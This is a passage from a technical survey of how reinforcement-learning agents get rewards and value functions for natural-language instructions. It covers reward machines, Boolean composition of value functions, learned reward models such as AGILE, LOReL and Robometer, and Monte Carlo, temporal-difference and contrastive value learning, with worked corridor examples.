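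The correct value and the correct action for cell 2 differ between the two situations. A policy that always goes right from cell 2 can reach the red door but then can't get back past cell 2. A policy that chooses its direction by coin toss will eventually touch both doors in order, but slowly. Adding one bit to the state to record whether the agent has touched the red door doubles the number of states from five to ten and makes the reward Markov again.

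Like the cell number, a robot's camera view from the middle of a corridor can be identical before and after the robot reaches the first door. SeeQ, the robot system described earlier, reduces the need for memory by scoring one subtask at a time.

### Temporal logic and reward machines

The designer has to decide what the memory should contain. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) defines rewards over whole histories, which covers every case. But a state that holds the whole history never repeats, so experience from one attempt is of little use in the next. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that such general rewards are a reasonable target for learning. A more practical approach is to work out from the instruction which facts about the past matter.

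Temporal logic gives a precise way to write such instructions. Linear temporal logic, the version most common in this work, adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". F means "at some point from now on" and G means "at every point from now on". The corridor instruction becomes

F(red and F blue),

or "at some point the agent touches red, and at some point from then on it touches blue". "Never touch the blue door" becomes G(not blue). Writing the formula also exposes an ambiguity in the English. The formula above allows the agent to touch blue before red as well as afterwards. Under a stricter reading that forbids this, an agent that starts in cell 0 has already failed, and its value there is 0 instead of 0.430.

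A reward machine records how much of an instruction of this kind the agent has completed. It is a finite automaton, with a fixed set of internal states and rules for moving between them. For the corridor, the states are "waiting for red", "waiting for blue" and "done". Touching the red door moves the machine from the first state to the second with no reward, and touching the blue door then moves it to "done" with a reward of 1. The agent's full state combines its cell with the machine's state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine's role as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markov, so that standard learning algorithms work again. According to *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026), earlier work usually computed a separate value function for each machine state, like the two rows of values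 in the table above. That paper instead uses one function over the combined state.

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) notes that reward machines can express everything that linear temporal logic can express about finite episodes. The paper's running example rewards an agent for reaching a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that is not a triangle. The number of machine states needed depends on the instruction. Touching ten doors in a fixed order takes eleven, but touching them in any order takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024, because the machine has to track which doors remain.

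Some instructions need more memory than any finite-state machine has. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) gives counting as an example and proposes a more expressive kind of machine for it. "Put back as many cups as you took out" is one such instruction if there is no limit on the number of cups, but a finite-state machine is enough if there are at most twelve.

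These methods also assume that something can detect the relevant events. A machine whose next transition requires "red" changes state only if a sensor or classifier signals that the agent has touched the red door.

### What memory does not fix

A value over states cannot represent an instruction to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, even if each state contains the full history. The test with lists of allowed actions applies to any set of states, and whenever an even mixture of the three moves is a best choice, so is rock alone. Rewarding the agent for playing each move equally often does not solve this, because the agent can earn that reward by repeating the three moves in a fixed order, which any opponent could predict.

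Limits on probabilities are also hard to represent. Take the instruction "deliver the soup as fast as you can, with at most a 1% chance of a spill". Suppose running has a 2% chance of a spill and walking has none, so the robot should walk. Now suppose there is an even chance that the customer cancels before the robot sets off. The overall chance of a spill from running falls to 1%, so the robot should run, although nothing about the delivery itself has changed. This violates independence, and Bowling and colleagues show that objectives with constraints on averages can violate it in general. Remembering more of the current attempt does not help, because the limit applies across all the attempts that might have happened.

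*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) replaces the single reward with several and accepts a policy if its value for each reward is above a set minimum. This handles the two-button example without any memory. If every press of green earns 1, the four policies are worth 0, 4.74, 5.26 and 10, and the two acceptable ones are in the middle. A second reward of −1 for each press of green allows an upper limit as well, and requiring a total between 2 and 8 picks out only those two. Miura proves that enough rewards and limits can pick out any set of policies that make fixed choices, provided that no acceptable policy takes each action in each state exactly as often as an unacceptable one. Limits can also specify the even mixture in rock, paper and scissors, at least among policies without memory, by requiring each move to make up at least a third of the discounted total.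 A value function of this type has to return several numbers for one instruction, so the agent can no longer just pick the action with the highest value.

The hardest cases concern what the agent is able to do. Skalse and Abate give the example of an instruction to always be *able* to return to the starting point. The agent may never go back, so a record of what it did cannot show whether it complied. For the same reason, linear temporal logic cannot express the instruction, though some branching logics, which describe alternative futures, can. In any one environment, an engineer can construct a suitable reward by listing the states from which return is possible and penalising all the others. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward works in every environment, and they object that making the list requires detailed knowledge that reinforcement learning is supposed to do without.

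They propose, but did not implement, a remedy in which the agent learns a second value function for how well it could get back to the start. The reward for the main task shrinks towards zero as this second value does. A language-conditioned value function might provide the second value when given the instruction "go back to the start", if it were accurate in places the agent seldom visits.

### "And", "or" and "not"

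Many instructions combine simpler ones. A person who asks for a blue ball wants something that is both blue and a ball, and an agent that already has values for "pick up something blue" and "pick up a ball" should not have to learn the combination from scratch. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, give rules for this. "And" takes the minimum of two value functions, "or" takes the maximum, and "not" reflects a value function between an upper and a lower limit:

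Q(not A) = Q(everything) + Q(nothing) − Q(A)

Q(everything) is the value function for a task in which every goal earns the high reward, and Q(nothing) is the value function for a task in which every goal earns the low reward.

The rules fail for ordinary value functions. Suppose an agent stands between a blue box and a red ball, each one step away, and the only blue ball is ten steps away. With γ = 0.9, "pick up something blue" has a value of 0.9 because of the box, and "pick up a ball" has a value of 0.9 because of the red ball. The minimum of the two is 0.9, but the correct value for "pick up a blue ball" is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349. Acting on the minimum also leaves the agent stuck, since moving towards any of the three objects takes it further from the box or the red ball and lowers the minimum to 0.81. An ordinary value reflects only the nearest suitable goal, so the information about the blue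 ball is lost before the two functions are combined.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore keep a separate value for every goal, as in Schaul and colleagues' V(s, g), but make each value also depend on the task. An agent that pursues one goal but reaches another receives a large penalty. The table gives these values for the example, with 0 for a goal that does not satisfy the instruction.

| Instruction | Blue box (1 step) | Red ball (1 step) | Blue ball (10 steps) | Value of the best goal |
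|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something blue | 0.9 | 0 | 0.349 | 0.9 |
| A ball | 0 | 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.9 |
| A blue ball (minimum) | 0 | 0 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
| Something blue or a ball (maximum) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.349 | 0.9 |
| Something not blue (reflection) | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

For "and", the agent first takes the minimum of the functions' values at each goal, then chooses the goal with the highest result. Both the order of these steps and the use of the minimum matter. Earlier methods approximated "and" with an average, which here would give the blue box a value of 0.45 and send the agent to it instead of the blue ball.

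The proof that the rules give optimal behaviour assumes that all the tasks share the same states, actions and transitions, and that each action has only one possible outcome. It also assumes that rewards differ only at the goals, where the episode ends, and that there is no discounting. In Nangue Tasse and colleagues' experiments, each step gives a reward of −0.1 and reaching the right goal gives 2, so the blue ball would have a value of 1.0 and the nearer objects 1.9. For the full set of logical laws to hold, each goal's reward must also be one of only two values, high or low.

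Under these conditions, an agent can solve many tasks after learning only a few. In a maze of four rooms with one goal in each, an agent learned to reach either of the top rooms and, as a separate task, either of the left rooms. It could then solve all 16 combinations of these two tasks, including "top or left, but not both". The method also worked in a video game with images as input, where an agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could immediately collect blue squares.

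*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that when there are only two possible rewards, the best route to a goal is the same in every task, and tasks differ only in which goals count. This is why every entry in the table above is either 0.9 raised to the distance or 0. An agent therefore needs to learn only Q(everything) and Q(nothing). Given an instruction, it works out which goals satisfy it, then copies the values for those goals from Q(everything) and the values for the other goals from Q(nothing).

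The maximum rule can fail when actions have random outcomes. Suppose one lever delivers a ball with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, a second does the same with a box, and a third always delivers one or the other with equal chance. The third lever is best for "get a ball or a box" because it never fails, but its value is only 0.5 for each object alone, so the maximum rule ranks it below the other two. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that, in the worst case, every possible set of goals calls for a different action, so no small collection of value functions is enough. Nangue Tasse and colleagues had reported that violating their assumptions made little difference in practice. In Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's maze with 16 goals, this held only when the agent's moves rarely slipped. As slips became more common, the combined policies fell further below the best achievable result.

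The logical "and" is also narrower than the English one. "Pick up the ball and the box" describes two events, while the minimum represents a single object that is both a ball and a box. Representing the English sentence requires an automaton that records which object the agent already has. Similarly, "not" in the algebra means finishing at some other goal, which is different from never doing something. Skill machines, which Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also test, combine the two approaches. An automaton tracks the order of events, and in each of its states the agent follows a value function built with the Boolean rules.

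### From sentences to Boolean expressions

The algebra starts from an expression such as "blue and ball", so the system must first translate the instruction into that form. *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Compositional Policies* (2021) trained a translator for BabyAI, a simulated grid world in which an agent receives instructions such as "pick up the blue box". The translator handled only "and", with six colours and three types of object, for 18 tasks in all. Errors in the underlying value functions added up when the system combined them, which made the translation harder to learn.

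*Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Nangue Tasse et al., 2025) extended the approach to "or" and "not" in a system called CERLLA. It starts with nine value functions, one for each colour and one for each object type, called world value functions because each covers every goal in the environment. Cohen and colleagues built all nine from the functions for "everything" and "nothing", which took 19 million steps of training without any language. An agent using any one of the nine picked up a suitable object 98% of the time.

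A language model, GPT-4, translates instructions into Boolean expressions over value functions. The value functions have names like "Symbol_0" and "Symbol_7", which don't indicate what they are for. GPT-4 proposes ten expressions for each instruction. The system builds the value function for each expression and lets the agent act on it for 100 episodes. If the agent succeeds in at least 92% of them, the instruction and the expression become an example for later prompts. When two expressions work for the same instruction, the system keeps the shorter one. GPT-4 thus learns by trial and error which symbol means "red", without any change to its parameters.

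Cohen and colleagues tested 162 instructions. These were the nine attributes, each alone and negated, and eight combinations for each of the 18 pairs of a colour and a type, such as "pick up a box or an object that is not yellow". CERLLA reached a success rate of 92% after 600,000 steps of learning with language. A version that received the correct expressions did equally well, so the remaining failures came from the value functions and the environment, not the translation. A single network that learned all the instructions directly reached about 80% after 21 million steps, which is more than CERLLA used even counting its pretraining. In a second experiment, the agents learned from half of the instructions. CERLLA did about as well on the other half, while the single network did much worse. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as its language model, CERLLA did no better than the single network.

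The comparison favours CERLLA in one respect, because Cohen and colleagues generated the instructions from the same Boolean operations built into the system. The nine symbols cannot express an instruction about order, manner or degree, such as "pick up the largest ball gently". While it learns what the words mean, CERLLA also needs an environment that already recognises success, because it uses the 100 trial episodes to learn which expression matches the reward that Cohen and colleagues programmed.

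## How can an agent learn from examples what an instruction rewards?

When nobody has programmed a reward, an agent can learn one from examples, such as pictures of finished tasks, recordings with descriptions, or demonstrations. Most of these examples show success, but the reward must also be low whenever the instruction is not fulfilled. Much of the work is therefore finding examples of failure or learning the reward without them.

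### Pictures of finished tasks

An instruction such as "build an L-like shape from red blocks" is awkward to turn into a program. The L can be anywhere and face any direction, and the positions of the other blocks do not matter. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, replaced the program with pairs of an instruction and a picture of a state that fulfils it. Their method, AGILE, trains a network called a discriminator, which takes an instruction l and a state s and returns D(l, s), the estimated probability that s fulfils l. Training reduces the loss

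L = −E[log D(l, s)] over the examples − E[log(1 − D(l, s))] over the agent's own states.

Training pushes the output of the discriminator D toward 1 for the examples and toward 0 for states the agent reached while following the instruction l. The agent receives a reward of 1 in states where D is above 0.5 and 0 elsewhere. It learns from this reward by ordinary reinforcement learning while the discriminator continues to train.

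The negative examples take no extra effort to collect, but they become wrong as the agent improves, because the correct Ls it builds enter the training data as failures. If the agent's states become indistinguishable from the positive examples, the discriminator's best estimate is D = 0.5 and success no longer earns a reward. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore rank the agent's states by D and discard the highest-scoring ones as probable successes. Keeping only the lowest 25% as negatives worked best. With larger shares, the agent learned faster at first but deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps. Keeping too few also hurts training, because the discarded states include the near misses that the discriminator would learn most from.

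With this filter, the agent carried out 99.5% of instructions about spatial relations, such as putting a red circle above a blue square. An agent trained on the true reward, with the help of an additional training task, reached 99.9%. Performance was just as good on instructions held out of training. The word "above" doesn't specify how far above, but Bahdanau and colleagues had decided it meant immediately above, and the discriminator learned this from the pictures alone. With 8,000 examples, however, the agent succeeded only 60% of the time, and the best results took more than 100,000.

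For shapes such as the L, the researchers wrote no reward function and judged the results by eye. The agent built the right shape in 58% of 200 trials. It succeeded in 92% of trials with four blocks but only 24% of those with eight, where blocks of the wrong colour got in the way.

### Failures that fulfil another instruction

An agent that fetches a green key when told to fetch a blue ball has failed, but the episode is still an example of how to fetch a green key. Hindsight experience replay stores such an episode a second time, replacing the original goal with the one the agent reached. If goals are coordinates, the new goal is the agent's final position, but language goals require a way to generate a sentence describing what the agent achieved.

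In *HIGhER*, Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019) used the agent's successful episodes to train a second network to produce an instruction from a final state. They then used this network to relabel failed episodes. In a grid world with instructions such as "Fetch a tiny light blue ball", a standard algorithm reached only about 10% success after five million steps. With relabelling, the agent did nearly as well as one whose failures received perfect descriptions, although the network's descriptions were right at most 78% of the time. In a separate test, an agent performed 80% as well as with perfect descriptions when each attribute in the descriptions had a 50% chance of being swapped for another.

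HIGhER makes better use of a reward but still needs the environment to signal which episodes succeeded. The network also cannot produce instructions such as "Do not pick the red ball" or "Pick the red ball or the blue key", because a single final state shows only the object the agent holds, not what the speaker would have ruled out or accepted instead.

*Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) removed the need for a success signal by asking people to describe recordings of a robot. Even a robot that moves at random sometimes closes a drawer, and a person can label that episode "close the drawer". The paper's method, LOReL, trains a classifier that takes the first image of an episode, the current image and an instruction, and returns the probability that the change between the images fulfils the instruction.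 Including the first image allows for instructions such as "move right", which depend on where the robot started. But two images do not show how the robot got from one to the other, so LOReL cannot represent "move in a circle slowly".

LOReL takes its negative examples from the same recordings in two ways. The first pairs the images with an instruction from another episode. This occasionally produces a false negative, for instance when "shut the drawer" and "close the drawer" describe the same event, and Nair and colleagues accept that noise. The second swaps the first and last images, so that a recording of a drawer being opened becomes an example of failing to open it.

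The swapped images helped most with tasks that move an object. On a real robot, with ten trials per task, LOReL opened the left drawer in 90% of trials with the swapped images and 30% without them. It moved a stapler in 50% of trials with them and in none without them. Success at reaching for a marker or a cabinet did not change. Without swapped examples, a classifier can do well in training by detecting that a drawer is present, whether or not it has moved.

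Nair and colleagues also turned instructions into numbers with a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, so the robot data did not have to contain every way of phrasing a task. In simulation, LOReL succeeded 56% of the time with the original instructions and 46% when volunteers rephrased them, for example as "Spin nozzle left" instead of "turn faucet left". When the language component learned only from the robot data, these figures were 40% and 21%.

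### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

A demonstration shows the steps taken as well as the outcome, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain those steps. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) made this reward depend on a natural-language command. The agent moved through simulated houses and received commands such as "go to the fruit bowl" or "move the pan to the living room".

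They assume that a demonstrator is more likely to take a route the more reward it collects. With τ for a route and r_θ for a reward network with parameters θ, the probability of a route is

p_θ(τ | l) ∝ exp(Σₜ γᵗ r_θ(oₜ, aₜ, l)),

where oₜ is what the agent can observe at step t. A route whose return is higher by 1 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely. Training looks for the parameters that make the demonstrations most probable, averaged over all the tasks:

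maximise E[log p_θ(τ | l)].

For one task, the direction in which to change the parameters is

Σ [ρ_demo(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)] ∇r_θ(o(s), a, l), summed over states and actions.

Here ρ_demo is how often the demonstrators take action a in state s, and ρ_θ is how often the best policy for the current reward does so. The update raises the reward for state-action pairs that occur more often in the demonstrations than under that policy, and lowers it for pairs that occur less often.

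Suppose the demonstrators in the corridor walk from cell 2 to the red door, while the current reward favours the blue one. The demonstrators visit cells 3 and 4, and the computed policy visits cells 1 and 0. The update therefore raises the reward in cells 3 and 4, lowers it in cells 1 and 0, and leaves cell 2 unchanged. As the computed policy starts to walk right, its visits become more like the demonstrators' and the updates shrink. By then, cell 3 has gained as much reward as the door, although the instruction is only about the door. Many different rewards would explain the same walk, and the demonstrations do not determine which is right.

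Each round of Fu and colleagues' training has four steps:

1. Pick a task, with its command and ten demonstrations.
2. Compute the best policy for the current reward by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly.
3. Work out how often that policy visits each state and takes each action there.
4. Update the reward network using the difference from the demonstrations.

Steps 2 and 3 require a complete map of the house, but the reward network takes only the command, the action and the views in four directions, with the objects in them already labelled. It can therefore score behaviour in an unmapped house. Because all tasks share one network, what it learns about "fruit bowl" in one house applies in the next.

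### Rewards or policies?

Fu and colleagues argue for learning rewards because a reward for "go to the fruit bowl" needs to be little more than a fruit-bowl detector, which works in any house, while a policy needs a different route in each one. To test this, they compared learned rewards with a policy that used nearly the same network and was trained to copy the optimal actions. An exact planner computed the best behaviour under the learned rewards.

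| Success rate (%) | Training tasks | New tasks, familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the optimal policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| Rewards inferred from demonstrations | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| Rewards learned from the true rewards | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |

The inferred rewards did much better than the copied policy in new houses (36.4% versus 8.5%), but the comparison is uneven because the exact planner had a map of each new house and the copied policy did not. The difference therefore reflects both a better way to learn the command and better information about the house.

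In a second experiment, the agent had no map to plan with and had to learn by trial and error in the house, using the inferred reward. It succeeded only 8.0% of the time in new houses, no better than the copied policy. Even a reward function trained on the true rewards gave only 9.2%, so most of the difficulty was in finding the goal. Fu and colleagues then added a shaping term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), to the reward at each step. Here Φ is the optimal value function, which again takes a map to compute. In the corridor, with the values for the red door, this term would be 0 for a step right from cell 2 and −0.154 for a step left, so the agent would get useful feedback before reaching the door.

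With shaping, the agent succeeded 57.5% of the time using rewards learned from the true ones, but only 14.9% of the time using the inferred rewards. The main obstacle was now the inferred rewards, not exploration. Fu and colleagues suggest that these rewards contain many small errors, like the extra reward in cell 3. The errors hardly affect an exact planner, because a large reward at the goal outweighs them, but an agent that has not yet found the goal can learn only from the errors. The inferred rewards also often rewarded the agent for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down.

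AGILE allows a cleaner test because the reward can be held fixed while the agent's surroundings change. Bahdanau and colleagues made all red squares immovable after training. The agent's success on instructions about red squares fell from 98% to 52% because it kept trying to move them. The discriminator, which supplies the reward, was still usable because what counts as success had not changed. With the discriminator frozen, further training raised the agent's success to 69.3%.

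Fu and colleagues also tested AGILE in their simulated houses. Its success rate in new houses was 15.1%, and it never learned to move objects. A similar discriminator trained with the exact planner matched the inferred rewards on the training tasks, with 66.9% success, but reached only 28.3% in new houses. A discriminator learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's, and it may rely on differences that don't affect whether the agent completes the task.

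These results support learning an instruction's meaning as a reward, provided that the agent can then plan or practise in each new place. Fu and colleagues accept that a policy may be better where practice would be too slow or dangerous. A value function is more like a policy than a reward because it depends on the layout of the place. If someone lengthens the corridor, a reward of 1 at the red door is still right, but the value of every other cell may change.

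Recent systems often learn several of these functions together. *DexWAC* (2026) uses the same demonstrations to train a policy, a critic and a model that predicts the consequences of actions. It then adapts the critic and the model to the robot's own attempts.

### One million recordings

Fu and colleagues' training loop plans with an exact map, which nobody has for a task like folding a towel, so it does not extend to most work with real robots. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model directly on labelled video, without planning. They collected just over a million recordings of people and 21 types of robot, each with an instruction. Most recordings show success, but the researchers deliberately included failed attempts.

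Robometer's main output is a progress score for each frame. For a successful recording of T frames, the target for frame t is t/T. A failed attempt has no such target. If a robot carries a marker to a pen holder and drops it, elapsed time does not show how much of the task is done, and labelling every frame by hand would be expensive. It is much easier to label which of two attempts was better. Liang and colleagues therefore add up three losses:

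L = L_progress + L_success + L_preference

The progress loss compares the predicted score with t/T. The success loss trains a separate output to be 1 when the task is complete and 0 before. For the preference loss, the model receives two videos and one instruction and predicts which video fulfils the instruction better. Every video is cut to eight frames so that the model can't use length to judge quality.

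The pairs of videos come from three sources:

- **Attempts of different quality.** Both videos have the same instruction, and one attempt went better than the other.
- **Different tasks.** The video that matches the instruction is the better one. The other has a progress target of zero in every frame, however well the robot performs its own task.
- **Rewound videos.** Part of a successful video plays backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work, and the progress target falls accordingly.

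AGILE and LOReL used similar negatives on a much smaller scale. Pairing a video with a different task's instruction can still produce an incorrect target. The collection includes both whole tasks, such as putting all the oranges in a basket, and their parts, such as picking up an orange. If a video of the whole task were paired with the instruction for the part, the target would be zero even though the robot did pick up an orange.

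The method still relies on human judgement. Many recordings continue after the task is finished, so the researchers watched ten from each source and set a typical end point for its tasks. When the end points within a source varied too much, they used its recordings only for comparisons.

### What the comparisons add

Liang and colleagues tested the scores by using them to rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, recorded in scenes that were new to the model. They measured agreement with the correct order using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 if as many pairs are wrong as right. Robometer scored 0.64, which would mean 82% of pairs were in the right order if there were no ties. The next best model, RoboReward, scored 0.50. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained on RoboReward's much smaller dataset, so its larger dataset explains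 only part of its lead.

| Training | Kendall's τ | Average gap between final scores of successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, but no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.64 | 0.32 |

All three versions tracked the passage of time in successful videos about equally well, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.95, so testing only on successes would have missed the difference between them. In a separate comparison, leaving out rewound videos lowered τ to 0.48, while leaving out pairs of different tasks lowered it only to 0.56. The smaller drop is unsurprising because the test compares attempts at the same task. Pairs of different tasks should matter more for matching videos to instructions, which Robometer also did better than its rivals.

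The pretrained model was essential. A network without this pretraining for vision and language together, trained on the same million recordings, scored 0.01.

### Robots trained on the scores

Liang and colleagues then used Robometer to train a robot arm to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. An existing policy succeeded in 20% of trials. They left that policy's parameters unchanged and used reinforcement learning to choose the random numbers from which it generates its movements. The reward at each step before success was the progress score minus 1. Because this is never positive, the robot could not gain by lingering near completion. After at most 45 minutes of practice, it succeeded in 85% of 20 test trials, compared with 55% when RoboReward supplied the reward. They also used Robometer to determine when to end each attempt, and all 18 successes it detected during training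 were real.

In a harder task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. The success rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer but did not improve with RoboReward. These are large gains, but each comes from one task with 20 test trials.

Robometer's scores also helped agents learn without new practice. Liang and colleagues used them as the reward to train value functions and policies on fixed sets of recordings of successful and failed attempts at two tasks. On average, the success rate was 2.4 times that of the best alternative. The lowest of the three discount factors they tried, 0.9, worked best with Robometer. When feedback is informative at every step, the value function does not need to account for rewards as far in the future.

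Robometer was less reliable at detecting failures. Averaged over seven tasks, it caught 77% of failed attempts but also flagged 30% of successful ones as failures. It has no direct information about forces, so it can miss a weak grip until the object falls. Its scores can also depend on how detailed the instruction is. In one recording of a robot making coffee, its progress estimate stalled or fell with a brief instruction but rose steadily with a detailed one.

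### Scoring behaviour that no demonstration shows

Robometer's training data cannot include every way to fail, and several groups now create failures for training. *DenseReward* (2026) divides a task into reaching, grasping, lifting, moving and placing, then disturbs planned movements to produce failures with a reward label for every moment. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) edits successful videos so that the robot handles the wrong object, closes its gripper on nothing or fails to let go. If the original frame has a progress score of 0.8, the edited frame gets −0.8. Harmless edits, such as a new background, don't change the score. The negative scores are a training convention and don't measure how bad a failure is. Robots trained with these scores succeeded in 86.8% of simulated trials and 71 of 80 real insertions. The system also receives a picture of the goal, so the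 instruction is not its only source of information about the goal.

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a progress score has no clear meaning once a robot has spilled a liquid or knocked an object out of reach. Its model learns only from successful recordings, without examples of failure. Given the instruction and recent images, it predicts how the scene should change over the next short interval, then compares that prediction with the actual change, both expressed as lists of numbers. The score is 1 if the change is in the predicted direction and as large as predicted, 0.35 if it is in the right direction but half as large, −0.3 if nothing changes, and −1 if it is the right size but in the opposite direction. A robot that pushes a mug away from the shelf therefore loses reward even if its gripper is close to the shelf. However, the model makes only one prediction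 for each situation, so a robot that completes the task by an unusual but valid route may lose reward too.

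## How are language-conditioned values learned from recorded behaviour?

The reward for "hang up the shirt" is 0 for the minute or two before the shirt is on the rod, and 1 once it is. A value function has to give informative numbers during that minute or two. Most robotics groups train it on recordings because practice on a real robot is slow. Each recording has an instruction l, a sequence of states and usually the actions taken. The training methods differ in the target they set for the value at each moment, and this target determines whose behaviour the value describes.

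### Monte Carlo regression

Monte Carlo regression takes the return that followed each moment in the recording and trains the network to predict it. For a network Q_θ with parameters θ, the loss is

L_MC = E[(Q_θ(sₜ, aₜ, l) − Gₜ)²].

Predicting the average return minimises the squared error, so the network learns the average return of whoever made the recordings, including their detours and mistakes. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that a single return can be noisy and is available only after the episode ends. In the corridor, the coin-tossing agent has an expected return of 0.42 from cell 2, but one attempt may take two steps and return 0.81, while another takes thirty steps and returns 0.04. The network needs many recordings to average out such differences.

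### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference (TD) learning looks only one step ahead in the recording and uses the network's own estimate for everything after that:

y = r_l(s) + γ Q_θ̄(s′, a′, l)

L_TD = E[(Q_θ(s, a, l) − y)²]

Here Q_θ̄ is an older copy of the network that changes slowly, which keeps the target steady. For the coin-tosser in cell 2, once the estimates for the neighbouring cells are right, the target is always either 0.27 or 0.58, a much narrower range than the Monte Carlo returns have. But any error in the estimate for s′ becomes part of the target for s, and then of the target for the state before s.

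The choice of the next action, a′, determines whose behaviour the value describes. SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action, uses the next action in the recording. Its value therefore describes the recorded behaviour, as in Monte Carlo regression. Best-of-N TD instead samples N candidate actions from a policy π and uses the one with the highest estimate:

a′ = argmax Q_θ̄(s′, a, l), over a₁, …, a_N sampled from π(· | s′, l)

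The value is then the expected return of an agent that picks the best of N proposals at every later step, even if no agent in the recordings acts this way.

Suppose two recordings are labelled "go to the red door". In the first, the agent steps right from cell 1 to cell 2, then turns back and stops at the blue door. In the second, it starts in cell 2 and walks to the red door. Monte Carlo regression gives a step right from cell 1 a value of 0, because the only attempt that included this step failed. SARSA also gives 0, because the next recorded action was the turn back. Best-of-N TD uses the higher value of the two actions in cell 2, which is 0.81 for the step right in the second recording, so it gives the step from cell 1 a value of 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. This is the correct value for the best policy, although neither recording shows the whole route.

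The method is less reliable when a candidate action does not appear in any recording. The network's estimate for that action is then a guess, and choosing the highest of several estimates favours guesses that are too high.

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compared Monte Carlo and TD training with targets that have the same expected value, the probability of success. On LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks, Monte Carlo training gave a slightly lower mean squared error (0.04, against 0.06 for TD). But TD predictions matched the order of events much better, with an average agreement score of 0.84, against 0.37 for Monte Carlo. As in the corridor, an agent's choices depend more on that order than on the average error.

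### Regression on the time remaining

If every recording ends with the task complete, its timestamps provide a target for each moment. With t_G for the time of completion, the target and the simplest loss are

v = max(0, t_G − t)

L_time = E[(V_θ(sₜ, l) − v)²].

This is Monte Carlo regression with a reward of −1 per second and no discounting, so it also describes the recorded behaviour. It covers only the attempts that finished, because a failed attempt has no completion time.

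Xia, Ren and colleagues (2026) note in *Robo-ValueRL* that human demonstrations contain mistakes, hesitation and locally poor actions. When people remotely controlled the robot to insert a chip into a slot with millimetre precision, they typically needed two or three tries. Labels based on time count the extra tries as part of the task.

### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning trains a model to tell which states followed an action and which came from elsewhere in the data. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang et al., 2022) showed that this also produces a value function. One network turns a state and action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a), called an embedding. Another turns a goal state g into an embedding ψ(g) of the same length. The score f is the inner product of the two embeddings, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and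 adding up the results.

Each training pair combines a state and action with a possible goal. In a positive pair, the goal is the state that the same recording reached k steps later, where k has probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹, so nearby states come up more often. In a negative pair, the goal comes from a random moment in the data. There are equally many of each. With σ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, the loss is

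L = −E[log σ(f)] over positive pairs − E[log(1 − σ(f))] over negative pairs.

Let p⁺(g | s, a) be the probability of drawing goal g for a positive pair, and p(g) the probability of drawing it for a negative pair. The derivation then has three steps:

1. Given s, a and g, the probability that the pair is positive is p⁺/(p⁺ + p). The loss is lowest when σ(f) equals this probability.
2. Setting 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) equal to p⁺/(p⁺ + p) gives eᶠ = p⁺/p. The inner product is therefore f = log p⁺(g | s, a) − log p(g).
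3. Because of how k is drawn, p⁺(g | s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵏ⁻¹ P(sₜ₊ₖ = g | s, a), summed over k = 1, 2, and so on. This is the expected discounted sum of a reward of 1 − γ for every step spent at g, which makes it a Q-function.

For a given goal g, the term log p(g) is the same for every action, so the action with the highest inner product also has the highest Q-value. Suppose the recorded agent in the corridor walks right and then stays at the red door. After a step right from cell 2, a positive pair has the red door as its goal with probability 0.9. If the agent first steps left and then walks right, the probability is 0.729. The two inner products differ by log(0.9/0.729) = 0.21, regardless of how common the red door is in the data. Inner products for different goals are not comparable, because log p(g) can differ between goals. The same 0.9 probability gives a higher inner product for a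 door that fewer recordings visit.

The value describes the recorded behaviour averaged over all the goals the agent was pursuing. If half the recordings were attempts to reach the blue door, they lower the estimated chance of reaching the red one. Eysenbach and colleagues describe their method as similar to Monte Carlo learning. To improve on the recorded behaviour, they train a policy to choose high-scoring actions, use it to collect new attempts, and repeat the process.

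### From goal states to sentences

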